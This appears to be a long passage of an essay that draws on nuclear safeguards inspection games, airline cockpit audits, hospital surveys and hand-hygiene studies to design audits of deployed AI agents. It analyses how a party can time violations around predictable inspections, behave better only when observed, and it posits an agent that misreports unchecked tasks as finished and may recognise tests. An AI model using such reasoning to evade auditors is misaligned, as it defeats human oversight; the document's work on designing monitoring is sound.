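Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculated how quickly a large plant could make weapon material. Their example plant had eight units of ten cascades each and could fuel about 30 large reactors. An operator who reconfigured one unit and fed it from the other seven could produce 12 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a month, or 17 if they started with ten days' stock of low-enriched uranium. An operator who reconfigured the whole plant could produce 13 in three days from a month's stock.

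These times exclude the work of changing the pipes and the short wait for the new cascades to settle. Goldston and colleagues describe their scenarios as a rough guide to the problem, not precise predictions. Even so, three days of enrichment is far shorter than the 3 to 12 months in the IAEA's table for low-enriched uranium, and yearly inspections would be too infrequent to catch it in time.

Random visits alone might not be enough either, because a high chance of detection doesn't ensure that detection is timely. Suppose the whole operation takes 14 days and inspectors make twelve visits a year on random dates. The chance that at least one visit falls within those 14 days is about 37%. If traces remain for another 90 days, the chance of finding them at some point within the year rises to about 98%, but by then the material may have left the plant.

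Goldston and colleagues want instruments to monitor continuously and inspectors to respond when something looks wrong. Their proposals include enrichment monitors on the main pipes, data from the scales that weigh uranium going in and out, and detectors for the gas that escapes when someone opens a pipe. But an operator could defeat several of these by claiming that a unit was closed for maintenance. Checking every such claim in person would be expensive for both the IAEA and the operator, so Goldston and colleagues also suggest seals on the connections that someone would need to open to rearrange the cascades.

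The instruments would need extremely low false-alarm rates. If each of the example plant's 24 enrichment monitors gave a false alarm on 1% of days, inspectors would have about 88 false alarms to investigate every year. Software that screens an agent's runs has the same problem on a larger scale. With 87,600 runs a year, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 876 false alarms.

### Dresher's inspection game

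The probabilities so far are for a violation on a fixed date, but a deliberate violator can choose the date and may react to what the inspector does. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) treated this as a game in which the inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as factory output under an arms treaty or earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

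The simplest useful version has two periods and one inspection. The inspected party can violate the agreement once or not at all, and sees whether the inspector comes in the first period. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none. The other party's score is the opposite. The inspector's scores are:

| | Party violates in the first period | Party waits |
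|---|---|---|
| Inspector comes in the first period | +1 | −1 |
| Inspector waits | −1 | 0 |

If the inspector inspects early and the other party has waited, no inspection is left and the party can safely violate in the second period, which is why the top-right score is −1. If both wait, the inspector will certainly inspect in the second period, so the party does best to comply.

Let the inspector come in the first period with probability p. Against a party that violates at once, the inspector's average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Against a party that waits, it is −p. A clever opponent will choose whichever is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by making them equal:

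2p − 1 = −p, so p = 1/3

The inspector's average score, which game theorists call the value of the game, is −1/3 in both cases. If the inspector chose the two periods with equal probability, the other party could wait and reduce that average to −1/2. The inspector should usually save the inspection for the second period because it deters a violation only until it is used.

The violator's best plan is also to act in the first period with probability 1/3. If both sides play this way, the inspector catches a violation with probability 1/9 and misses one with probability 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases, no violation occurs because the inspector has not yet used the inspection. An auditor who counted only the violations caught would overlook this deterrence, which is most of what the inspection achieved.

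By the same reasoning, an inspector with one inspection and twelve periods should come in the first period with probability 1/13, and the value falls to −11/13, or about −0.85. With four inspections, the value rises to about −0.42.

These results depend on assumptions about what the inspected party can observe and how large the penalty is, and an auditor might be able to change both. If the inspected party can't tell whether the inspector has already used the inspection, the inspector can choose each period with probability 1/2, and the value rises from −1/3 to 0. An auditor who reads logs from secretly chosen past dates has this advantage. If the penalty for being caught is eight times the gain from an undetected violation, the inspector needs to inspect in the first period only one time in ten, and the violator's average gain falls from 1/3 to 1/10.

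### Later work on timing and effort

According to the survey *Inspection games in arms control*, later researchers added statistical decision theory to these games, because nuclear inspectors measure material imperfectly and have to decide whether a discrepancy is real. From 1985, new arms treaties and the perceived failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea raised harder questions about verification.

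Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty were among the researchers who applied game theory to the timing of safeguards inspections. In one kind of timing game, the inspector's loss is the length of time a violation goes undetected, rather than a fixed −1. Suppose inspectors always check a plant at the end of the year and can make one extra visit before then. If a violator knows the extra visit will be at the end of June, they can start at the beginning of January or July and go undetected for six months.

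A secret random inspection date can reduce the average delay before a violation is discovered to about 4.4 months, or 1/e of a year, where e is about 2.718. The inspector picks a date s, measured as a fraction of the year, between 0 and 1 − 1/e, with probability density 1/(1 − s). The visit therefore falls in roughly the first seven and a half months, with later dates in that period more likely. The expected delay is the same whenever the violator starts within this period, and starting after it would leave less time before the year-end check.

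But the random date helps only if the violator must act without knowing whether the visit has happened. A violator who can see that the year's only visit is over will start the next day. At best, the inspector can then guarantee detection within six months, which the fixed midyear visit already achieves.

An inspector may also have to divide time between two sites. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, which analyzes this problem for the IAEA's work, shows that the best division depends on how the chance of detection grows with effort. Suppose one day at a site gives a 10% chance of finding a violation and two days give 50%. An inspector with two days can spend both at one randomly chosen site, which gives each site a 25% chance of detection, while splitting them gives each site only 10%. If one day instead gives a 40% chance and two days give 50%, the inspector should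 visit both sites, because each then has a 40% chance of detection instead of 25%.

For AI agents, splitting the time among teams is probably better when an auditor can check a rule at a glance. When a violation makes sense only after days of reading, an auditor might do better to study one randomly chosen team in depth than to spend an hour with each.

### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

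The sampling formula requires a known number of separate items. Plutonium containers are easy to count, but agent runs are harder because a run can launch other agents, pause for days or continue a task that another run began. The auditor may also depend on the company for the count. Even a perfect random sample from a list of runs provides no information about runs missing from the list. Safeguards inspectors have an equivalent problem with undeclared material, which they can't find by sampling declared containers.

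The auditor also has no equivalent of a significant quantity. In the plutonium store, the thief had to falsify ten containers to obtain enough material. An AI agent might leak a password or delete a database in one run, so D could be 1. Sampling is then the wrong method unless software first screens every run.

Nobody knows the "conversion time" for an AI agent either. The IAEA can estimate how long chemists and engineers would need to turn a given material into weapon parts. An agent might send money irrevocably within a second, while a gradual increase in its access to files could take months to become dangerous. An auditor could set a timeliness goal for each kind of harm, but would have to base it on judgement or on how quickly the company could reverse the damage. Goldston and colleagues' calculations suggest that even the nuclear estimates can mislead when technology makes a route to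 a weapon much faster.

Finally, Dresher's game has one violator who knows the rules and plans against the inspector. In an AI company, managers might hide something that the agent does openly, or the agent might hide something from the managers. Hundreds of copies of the agent could behave differently from one another. Nobody plans a software fault, so it may occur during an announced visit.

Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, relaxed part of this assumption for arms treaties. In his model, the other side might be determined to violate, certain to comply, or willing to violate unless the risk of detection deters it. The inspector knows only the probability of each. Weissenberger found that under some conditions it is best not to verify at all, which could happen, for instance, if false alarms would do more harm than the few violations that checking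 would prevent. An AI auditor could use a similar model for a company's managers. It is harder to apply to the agent, because nobody can say with much confidence whether the prospect of an audit deters it.

### Proposals for an AI version of the IAEA

Several researchers have proposed international bodies or treaties for AI that borrow from nuclear safeguards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Belfield's plan for an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, together with an agreement on secure chips modelled on the non-proliferation treaty. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty whose members would verify one another's compliance. Ramiah and colleagues would combine registers of AI chips with limits on how much computing each chip could do.

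Most of these proposals depend on measuring computing power in place of uranium. Training a large model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could in principle detect and measure it. Ansari assessed 20 ways of doing this with hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

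Methods that already work also have weaknesses. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from electricity use alone. He doesn't expect hardware that nobody can break into, but it should make tampering evident afterwards, as an IAEA seal does.

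Even a perfect chip meter would reveal little about whether a deployed agent followed its instructions, because a run that followed them and one that didn't can use the same amount of computing. But it could help auditors detect runs missing from the logs. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and Ansari rates these records as usable today. If they show far more computing than the agent's logged runs can explain, the auditor has a reason to ask what else was running. The check would miss work the company did on its own machines or bought from another provider.

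## Airlines: observing ordinary flights across the route network

Airlines have a milder problem than nuclear inspectors, who have to plan for a host that may be deceiving them. Pilots rarely want to defeat an audit, but they may fly more carefully when someone is watching. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat (the jump seat) on ordinary scheduled flights and records how the crew works. Each flight is a short observation window, and the airline spreads these windows over its routes and aircraft types.

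The method grew out of a 1994 request from Delta Air Lines, which asked the University of Texas to help find out whether pilots applied the airline's new teamwork training in normal operations. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) recall in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* that observers collected more than 450 observations within three months. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, later set out the method in a manual, *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002). By late 2018, according to AIN (2018), a company that Klinect founded to run these audits had assisted with nearly 150 of them, covering 25,000 observations, or about 170 per audit.

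### What an observer counts

Observers record threats and errors. A threat is something outside the crew's control that makes a flight harder, such as a storm or an air traffic controller's mistake. An error is something the crew does, or fails to do, that departs from the rules or from what the crew or airline intended. Observers also note whether anyone caught the error and whether it put the aircraft at unnecessary risk, for example by taking it to the wrong altitude.

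ICAO's sample form describes a flight from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles. Building work had closed the last 2,000 feet of the departure runway, and the captain didn't mention this in his briefing, so the observer recorded a mismanaged threat. The first officer forgot to set the speed markers for take-off. He also skipped the checklist item that should have revealed the mistake, and noticed the unset markers only as the aircraft accelerated down the runway. After take-off he called too soon for the flaps to come up, but the captain caught this error and waited to raise them until the aircraft reached the right speed.

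The form includes a test of whether the approach to landing is stable. At three heights, the observer checks five conditions, including the aircraft's speed, rate of descent and flight path. Airlines often compare successive audits by the share of approaches that fail such a test.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005) gives results from 1,310 flights by US airlines. Crews made at least one error on 64% of the flights. Of all errors, 43% occurred during descent, approach and landing, and only 4% during cruise. An observer who watched a random half-hour of a long flight would usually see the cruise and miss most of the errors, which is a good reason to follow each flight from gate to gate.

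### Choosing the flights

ICAO recommends observing about 50 randomly selected crews in a large fleet and about 30 in a smaller one, where a fleet is all of an airline's aircraft of one type. It advises airlines to treat results from fewer than 25 crews as case studies. A crew observed on several flights counts only once, because those flights are likely to be similar. To evaluate an airport, observers should watch at least ten flights into and out of it.

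ICAO describes samples of 30 and 50 crews as statistically valid, but samples this small give only rough estimates. If a fault occurs on a third of flights, the margin of error is 17 percentage points with 30 crews and 13 with 50. If observers watch 50 flights and never see a particular fault, it could still occur on almost 6% of flights.

*State of the Art LOSA* (Joseph and Moulin, 2005), a critical review for the French civil aviation authority, describes how the method's designers divide observations among fleets. A fleet with 10% of the daily departures gets about 10% of the observations, or about 17 in an audit of 170 flights. The sample then resembles the airline's schedule, but small fleets may get too few observations to support conclusions about them, and 17 is well below ICAO's minimum. The airline could observe extra flights in a small fleet, as long as it gave that fleet's flights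 less weight in the overall average.

Observers also record the route and each pilot's experience and home base. An airline can then check whether its sample has missed a base or contains too many new pilots. ICAO expects most airlines to audit only part of their operations at a time. One large international carrier began with its domestic flights and planned a separate audit of the international ones.

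The observations usually take three to eight weeks. ICAO advises against spreading them over a much longer period because the effort may become diluted. A short window makes the audit easier to run but covers only part of the year, so an airline that observes flights only in May and June will learn little about how its crews cope with snow. For an AI agent that can change within a week, the same number of observations spread over the year would be more informative.

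Observers' time limits the size of an audit. ICAO gives the example of an airline that wants to observe 100 domestic flights. It suggests four observers, each watching two flights a day for ten days, but they would cover only 80. Klinect and colleagues try to limit each observer to 15 flights, because writing up one flight can take three or four hours. At that limit, the airline would need seven observers.

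Some observers will be stricter than others, so results from the same observer will tend to be similar. If the correlation between flights with the same observer were 0.05, 150 flights shared among ten observers would provide only about as much information as 88 independent flights. ICAO has observers work across several fleets, which helps prevent one strict observer from making a single fleet look worse than the rest.

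### Permission, confidentiality and checking

Any crew can refuse to be observed. If a crew refuses, the observer doesn't question the decision and asks a crew on another flight. Klinect and colleagues say refusals are few, though they give no figures, and advise airlines to suspend an audit if many crews refuse.

Rare refusals have little effect on the estimate of a common fault. If 2% of crews refuse an observer and observers find unstable approaches on 20% of the other flights, the true rate would be only 21.6% even if every crew that refused flew an unstable approach. Refusals matter much more for a rare, serious fault, because the 2% could include every crew that commits it.

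Observers leave names, dates and flight numbers off the form. Managers and the pilots' union sign an agreement that nobody will use the observations to discipline a pilot, and pilots receive a letter about the audit at least two weeks before it starts. They therefore know an audit is coming, but not necessarily which of their flights an observer will choose. Managers and the union can each list candidate observers and pick people who appear on both lists.

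After the flights, a panel of about three to five people from the airline and the union checks the records. If an observer has marked a pilot down for omitting a call that the airline's procedures don't require, the panel deletes that error. It can correct a misclassified event, but can't add one the observer missed. Joseph and Moulin suspect observers miss some events at the end of flights. In one set of results, only 2% of the recorded errors occurred while crews were taxiing in and parking, and they suggest that tired observers may have been paying less attention by then.

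Joseph and Moulin also criticise the decision not to interview crews after the flight about their actions. An observer who hears a pilot use the wrong words on the radio can't always tell whether the pilot misspoke, didn't know the correct phrase or chose to ignore it. The designers worry that an interview would feel like an examination and that pilots' explanations would make the data less objective. Both concerns are reasonable, but without an interview, the observer has to partly guess why an error happened.

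### Continental's repeated audits

Continental Airlines worked with the University of Texas on the first audit of threats and errors in 1996. ICAO's manual reports results for 1996 and 1998 from an unnamed airline, probably Continental, that pioneered the method.

| Measure | 1996 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that crews caught and corrected | 15% | 55% |
| Checklist errors | 25% | 15% |
| Approaches that failed the stability test | 34.2% | 13.1% |

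Between the audits, the airline revised its procedures and checklists and changed its training. ICAO gives a total of 100 flights for the period without saying how many came from each year. If there were 50 in each, the 21-point fall in unstable approaches has a margin of error of 16 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The fall in checklist errors could easily be chance. The rise in the share of errors that crews caught is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from pilots learning to point out mistakes aloud, which would make it easier for observers to notice when crews caught them.

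The airline also changed its test for a stable approach. ICAO says the 1998 criteria were stricter. If so, the real improvement was larger than the figures show. But ICAO also says the airline replaced its "perfect approach" standards with defined tolerances, which sounds more lenient. Rescoring the 1996 flights by the 1998 criteria would be the best way to settle this, if the original records contain enough detail.

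The two audits may not have covered the same routes either. According to Flight Safety Foundation, Continental did a "spot" audit in 1998 of its South American operations, where some airports lie among mountains. If ICAO's 1998 figures come from that audit, the two audits covered different kinds of flying. The improvement could then be more impressive than it looks, because crews achieved it in harder conditions, but nobody could calculate its size from the published percentages.

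Continental audited its whole network in 2000 and again in 2004. Don Gunther, who managed its human factors training, reported 70% fewer non-conforming approaches in the 2000 audit than in the 1996 audit. Klinect and colleagues quote this as proof that the method works, but give no sample sizes. Flight Safety Foundation calls the 2000 audit the first of its kind to cover the whole system, so the 1996 audit probably covered less of it.

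### When routes or aircraft change between audits

A change in the mix of routes observed can make an airline appear to improve even if no crew has, just as a change in task mix can for an AI agent. If 10% of approaches are unstable on an airline's domestic routes and 30% on its mountain routes, cutting the mountain routes from half of the observed flights to a tenth would lower the overall rate from 20% to 12%. The airline can avoid this by comparing each group of routes separately or by giving each group the same weight in both audits.

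Weighting can't help with a new aircraft type, because there are no earlier flights on that type to compare with. The airline can report that its approaches have become safer overall, but can't tell how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the aircraft. An auditor has the same difficulty when a company replaces an AI agent's model and rewrites the agent's instructions in the same month.

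Even if the routes are identical, other things may have changed between audits, so it helps to have a comparison group. The airline could train the crews of one fleet first and observe both that fleet and one not yet trained in both audits. If unstable approaches fell from 30% to 15% in the trained fleet and from 30% to 22% in the other, the training could account for about 7 points of the 15-point fall.

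Airlines also tend to act on whatever looked worst in the first audit, and some of those results will have been bad luck. If the true rate of unstable approaches is 20% at each of 20 airports, and observers watch ten approaches at each, there is a 92% chance that the observed rate will be 40% or more at one or more airports. The airline might give crews who fly to such an airport special training and find a rate near 20% in the next audit, even if the training did nothing. It could avoid being misled by observing a fresh sample of approaches there before starting the training.

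### Whether crews behave naturally

ICAO and the Texas researchers argue that crews behave normally once they trust that the observer can't harm their careers. After more than 2,200 observed flights, Klinect and colleagues know of no pilot who has been disciplined because of an observation. Gunther says that Continental's pilots at first accepted observers because they had been promised they wouldn't be punished, and that most openly welcomed them in later audits.

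During audits, crews make plenty of mistakes in front of observers and deliberately break some rules. ICAO reports that certain procedures are "routinely ignored or modified". A crew determined to impress the observer would presumably follow them. Observation therefore doesn't produce perfect behaviour, but the same crews might break more rules when alone.

The effect probably varies with the type of error. Pilots may not notice a shortcut that everyone around them takes, so they are likely to take it in front of an observer too. When observed, they can more easily avoid breaking rules they are aware of, such as by chatting during a critical stage of the flight or skipping a checklist. Observers' figures for deliberate rule-breaking are therefore better treated as minimums. Joseph and Moulin also warn that an observer can make the cockpit too formal.

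Growing trust can distort a comparison between audits. If crews are more relaxed with observers the second time, they may show more of their usual errors, and a real improvement will look smaller than it is. If they have learned what observers look for, the improvement may look larger than it is.

### Observers and flight recorders

Many airlines also monitor data from the aircraft's own recorders, which can cover every flight. If a dangerous event occurs once in 5,000 flights, an audit of 170 flights has about a 3% chance of including one, while an airline that records 200,000 flights a year should find about 40.

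Recorders capture less context than observers do. Gunther describes a case in which one pilot sets his altimeter correctly to 29.32 and the other enters 30.32, then levels off 1,000 feet from the assigned altitude. The recorder can show the wrong altitude, but an observer could also notice that the first pilot never said the number aloud. Saying it might have alerted his colleague. Observers can also learn from successes, such as a crew that corrects its speed before the approach becomes unstable, while the monitoring software may flag only the approaches that go wrong.

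The two methods work well together. ICAO advises airlines to use recorder data and confidential reports to decide what observers should look for. Recorder data can also be used to check the observers' results independently. According to ICAO, the airline's recorder data showed a similar decline in unstable approaches in the 1996 to 1998 comparison. The recorder data is better evidence of a real improvement than the observers' small samples, though ICAO doesn't give the figures.

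Recorders could also help test whether crews behave naturally when observed. An airline could compare observed flights with unobserved ones on the same routes, in the same aircraft type and season. If 10% of observed approaches were unstable and 20% of the others were, the observers would probably be changing how crews fly. Klinect and colleagues report no such comparison, and their confidentiality rules would make one difficult, because observers don't record dates or flight numbers. A trusted outsider could use those details to match the flights, then delete them and give the airline only the averages. Even then, the test would miss changes in anything the recorder doesn't measure, such as whether the pilots read the checklist aloud.

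## Hospitals: unannounced surveys and the effect of being watched

Hospital researchers have compared observed and unobserved work, which the airline audits did not do. One group compared death rates in inspection weeks with those in the weeks before and after. Others used electronic soap and hand-rub dispensers, which count each use even when no auditor is present.

### Unannounced but expected

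The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, calls its inspections surveys. An organisation can be surveyed at any time from 18 to 36 months after its last full survey, according to the *On-site Survey Process Fact Sheet*. Hospitals get no advance notice, though some smaller organisations, such as sleep centres, get seven days' notice, according to *The Unannounced Survey Process Fact Sheet*. A survey's length depends on what the organisation reports in its application. In *Preparing for the Joint Commission*, Stefanacci told the doctors at his hospital to expect five days. The Joint Commission explains that surveyors select patients at random, trace their care through the medical records, question the staff who treated them, and watch doctors and nurses at work.

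Hospitals can still anticipate an unannounced survey. Yale New Haven Hospital's *The window is now open* told staff that a visit had become possible. According to *Preparing for Your Next Survey*, the Joint Commission posts its notices on a website by about 7:30 a.m. *JCAHO, unannounced* describes how staff at a California hospital were ready for surveyors in January 2006 because they had checked that website every morning.

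The 36-month limit also makes late surveys easier to predict. If every week of the 18-month period were equally likely, the chance of a survey in the first week would be 1 in 78. A hospital that had waited 30 months would face a 1 in 26 chance of a survey in the next week, rising to about 1 in 4 with a month to go. An auditor could avoid this by giving every week the same 1% chance, regardless of past surveys, but about a fifth of hospitals would then go more than three years without a visit.

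### Deaths in survey weeks

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, used the surprise dates as a natural experiment. They studied patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, at 1,984 hospitals surveyed between 2008 and 2012. They compared patients admitted during a survey week with those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

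| | Survey weeks | Surrounding weeks | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 244,787 | 1,462,339 | |
| Deaths within 30 days, all hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 points (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Deaths within 30 days, major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 points (−0.74 to −0.03) |

The two groups of patients were very similar. The average age in both was just under 73, 55.5% of each group were women, and their reasons for admission and the procedures they had in hospital were much the same. Hospitals don't seem to have turned patients away during the survey week, since they admitted almost exactly six times as many in the six surrounding weeks. But adjusting for patients' social and clinical characteristics reduced the overall difference from 0.18 points to 0.12, so small differences in who was admitted probably explain some of it.

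To test whether chance could explain the result, the researchers shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times and recalculated the change in mortality each time. The real fall was larger than 99.5% of the changes calculated from shuffled dates. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect remains uncertain, with an interval for all hospitals of 1 to 22 deaths avoided per 10,000 admissions.

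No single hospital could have detected this difference. Each contributed, on average, about 123 survey-week admissions over the whole study, and the adjusted difference among that many patients is about one-seventh of a death.

Nobody knows why fewer patients died. If staff had mainly been following the rules that surveyors check, infections caught in hospital should have fallen, but Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in *Clostridium difficile* infections. They also found none in deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital or in two measures of patient safety. These events are much rarer than deaths from all causes, so the study could have missed a small improvement. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* reports the researchers' suggestion that doctors and nurses were generally more vigilant. Teaching hospitals may have improved most because they have more staff and prepare intensively for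 surveys. A hospital might also put its most experienced people on duty during the survey week, which would help patients even if nobody became more careful. AcademyHealth cautions that the study is observational and covers only Medicare patients.

The comparison may also understate how much care changed. A patient admitted on the last day of a survey received most of their care after the surveyors had left, and one admitted the day before it began received much of theirs while the surveyors were there. Barnett and colleagues report that mortality returned to its earlier level once survey weeks ended, so whatever hospitals did differently didn't last. The Joint Commission, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, responded by urging hospitals to work out what they do differently in survey weeks and do it all year.

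### Hand-washing in view of an auditor

Hospitals commonly send auditors to watch whether staff clean their hands. The usual measure is compliance, the percentage of times staff clean their hands when they should, such as when entering or leaving a patient's room. Medical researchers call changes in behavior caused by being watched the Hawthorne effect.

*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) measured the effect of being watched with an electronic system that tracked auditors' locations and recorded every use of soap and hand rub in two units of a teaching hospital for eight months. Dispensers within an auditor's sight were each used 3.75 times an hour. That was 2.5 times the rate for dispensers out of sight at the same time (1.48) and 3.5 times the visible dispensers' own rate in the previous week (1.07).

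Auditors' choice of busy corridors at busy times is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because the rate was only 1.50 in the last few minutes before they arrived. Use didn't change significantly inside patients' rooms, which suggests that staff reacted to seeing an auditor rather than to knowing that an audit was under way.

The study's main weakness is that a dispenser can't count the times when someone should have cleaned their hands and didn't, so three times as many uses doesn't mean three times the compliance. If staff already cleaned their hands at 40% of opportunities, compliance couldn't triple. Some of the extra uses would have to come from additional opportunities, or from people cleaning their hands unnecessarily.

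A study in an intensive care unit in São Paulo, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, avoided this problem by using infrared sensors to count opportunities as well. When people and sensors monitored the unit at the same time, people recorded 64.7% compliance and the sensors 70.6%. With no human observer present, the sensors recorded 40.3%. The two methods roughly agreed when used together, so a difference between them can't explain the much larger drop. However, the sensors ran day and night in only two rooms. If human observers came mostly during the day, some of the drop may be due to worse compliance at night.

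Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, controlled for time of day. A student openly observed two rooms in a German intensive care unit from 6:30 to 9:00 on ten weekday mornings. Wi-Fi-connected sanitizer dispensers recorded use in those rooms on both observed and unobserved days. Staff cleaned their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour with the student present and 2.6 times on mornings without an observer. Use fell back as soon as each session ended. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, 2020) also found that the effect was short-lived after auditors left.

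The student recorded 70% compliance. Rahe and colleagues reduce this by 24% to estimate true compliance at about 53%, but the fall from 3.9 to 2.6 is 33%, which would give 47%. Either estimate is valid only if staff had the same number of opportunities on both kinds of day. A correction from one audit also may not apply to another. In the same unit, a well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded 80% to 85% over the years, perhaps because staff took more care in front of someone with authority.

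### Longer sessions and more of them

Observers usually need time to collect enough data, but that time may also let staff notice them. In *Establishing Evidence-Based Criteria for Directly Observed Hand Hygiene Compliance Monitoring Programs*, Yin, Reisinger and colleagues (2014) divided one-hour sessions at three hospitals into periods with different levels of hand hygiene compliance. When staff left a patient's room, compliance was 56.2% for the first 14 minutes, 60.5% until minute 50, and 66.0% after that. When they entered, it rose from 40.4% to 43.4% after 38 minutes. If opportunities to clean hands were spread evenly over the hour, average compliance on exit would be 60.4%, about four points higher than in the first 14 minutes.

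Yin and colleagues therefore recommend sessions of about 15 minutes. *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, a later trial, combined that limit with a cover story to hide the observers' purpose. Short sessions probably reduce the bias but can't be relied on to remove it, because dispenser use in Srigley and colleagues' study jumped when auditors arrived. Staff may recognise a familiar auditor immediately but take longer to notice a stranger.

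Short stops can also make an estimate more precise. In *Monitoring Hand Hygiene via Human Observers*, Fries, Segre and colleagues (2012) used wearable sensors to record 33,721 entries to and exits from rooms in an intensive care unit over two weeks, then simulated observers who each had one hour. Compared with observers who stood still, those who moved every 1 to 15 minutes saw 16% fewer hand-hygiene opportunities, because walking took time, but 17% more different staff members. The typical error in the compliance estimate fell from 23 points to 17. Repeated observations of one nurse add less information than observations of different nurses, just as runs from a single window add less than runs from different windows.

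To plan the number of sessions, an auditor first needs to know how many opportunities to observe. *Give Directly-Observed Hand Hygiene Compliance Monitoring a Chance* (2014), a blog post about Yin and colleagues' study, gives the example of a unit that has 80% compliance this month and wants to reach 90% next month. It should observe 108 opportunities in each. That number matches a standard formula for comparing a sample with a fixed rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change:

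n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. With 0.8 and 0.9, the result is 107.3, which rounds up to 108. But this formula treats the first month's 80% as exact, when the unit knows it only from a sample. Allowing for sampling error in both months gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

This comes to 196 opportunities a month, close to the 200 per unit that Fries and colleagues cite from the World Health Organization. Both formulas assume that the opportunities are independent.

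For other starting rates and for improvements of 5 or 10 points, Yin and colleagues recommend observing between 79 and 723 opportunities per period. The number of sessions this takes depends on how busy the ward is. Yin's observers saw 11,444 opportunities in 3,432 hours, so at that pace it would take about 130 sessions of 15 minutes to see 108 opportunities. In the busier unit that Fries and colleagues studied, a well-placed observer could see 108 in about 11 sessions.

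APIC, a professional association for infection-control staff, argues in *More is Not Always Better* (2024) that 50 observations per unit per month are enough. CMM's *Reducing the Number of Hand Hygiene Observations* (2024) compared samples of different sizes from 390,371 observations at 29 facilities and found 50 comparable to 200. It estimates that a hospital with 12 units could save over $50,000 a year. The argument is reasonable if the hospital only wants a rough figure, but at 80% compliance the margin of error is 11 percentage points with 50 independent observations and 5.5 with 200. Finding no significant difference is also weak evidence that the smaller sample is good enough, because small samples make differences harder to detect.

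### More windows don't remove the bias

APIC's comparison couldn't reveal an observer effect that raised compliance in every sample. Fries and colleagues' simulation couldn't either, because their imaginary staff behaved the same whether or not anyone was watching. Both studies dealt with sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the whole. Sampling error shrinks as the auditor adds windows, but a bias that affects every window stays the same size. The average squared error of an estimate is:

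mean squared error = bias² + variance

The imaginary AI agent from the earlier calculations reports a task as finished without checking it in 5% of runs. Suppose its users give it easier work whenever they know an auditor is watching, which lowers the rate to 3%. The auditor observes windows of ten runs each, with an intra-window correlation of 0.05.

| Windows | Average estimate | 95% range around it | Typical total error |
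|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3% | 0.5% to 5.5% | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 3% | 1.7% to 4.3% | 2.1 points |
| 400 | 3% | 2.4% to 3.6% | 2.0 points |

With 25 windows, the range still includes the true 5%, but with 400, the auditor does sixteen times as much work and is more confident in the wrong answer. Random dates don't help if users learn that the auditor is watching as soon as a window begins, though they do protect against the separate bias of choosing unrepresentative times. In the systematic review *Validity of hand hygiene compliance measurement by direct observation*, 65% of the studies included no measurements at night.

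To estimate the observer effect, the auditor needs a second measure that also covers unobserved time. Suppose software screens every run for unchecked results and flags 3.6% of runs in observed hours and 6.0% in the rest. The auditor found the fault in only 3% of the observed runs, so the software overcounts. If it overcounts by the same proportion in unobserved hours, the auditor can multiply 3% by 6.0/3.6 to get the true rate for those hours, 5%.

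This works only if the observed and unobserved hours would otherwise have involved similar work, so the auditor should still choose the windows at random and compare the same times of day. The visit must also not change how the second measure is collected. If users flag their own agent's mistakes, they may do so more diligently while the auditor is there. The model may also recognise a test, so the software should run in the same way throughout.

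People can react to an automatic record too. Rahe and colleagues installed their dispensers before the study and gave staff six months to get used to them. If permanent recording makes people more careful all year, the auditor can no longer measure how they behaved before recording began. That matters little when the aim is to describe the deployment as it now runs.

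## Published schedules: air monitoring one day in six and a simulated AI audit

Hospital staff cleaned their hands more often once an auditor came into view. Air monitoring in the United States is a rare case where we can measure how people act when they know the monitoring dates in advance. For years the government published those dates, while a satellite collected data on the days in between.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

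The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particles in outdoor air and uses ground monitors, run by state and local agencies, to decide whether each county meets the limits. Many of these monitors draw air through a filter, which someone has to collect and send to a laboratory. In 1993 the EPA estimated that a site cost about $41,000 a year if it ran every day and $21,000 if it ran every sixth day. It allowed many sites to run every sixth day and published a calendar of the dates before each year began.

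The calendar is a sensible sampling plan because the monitored days rotate through the week and no obvious natural or commercial cycle lasts six days. Its weakness is that anyone can look up the next monitoring date.

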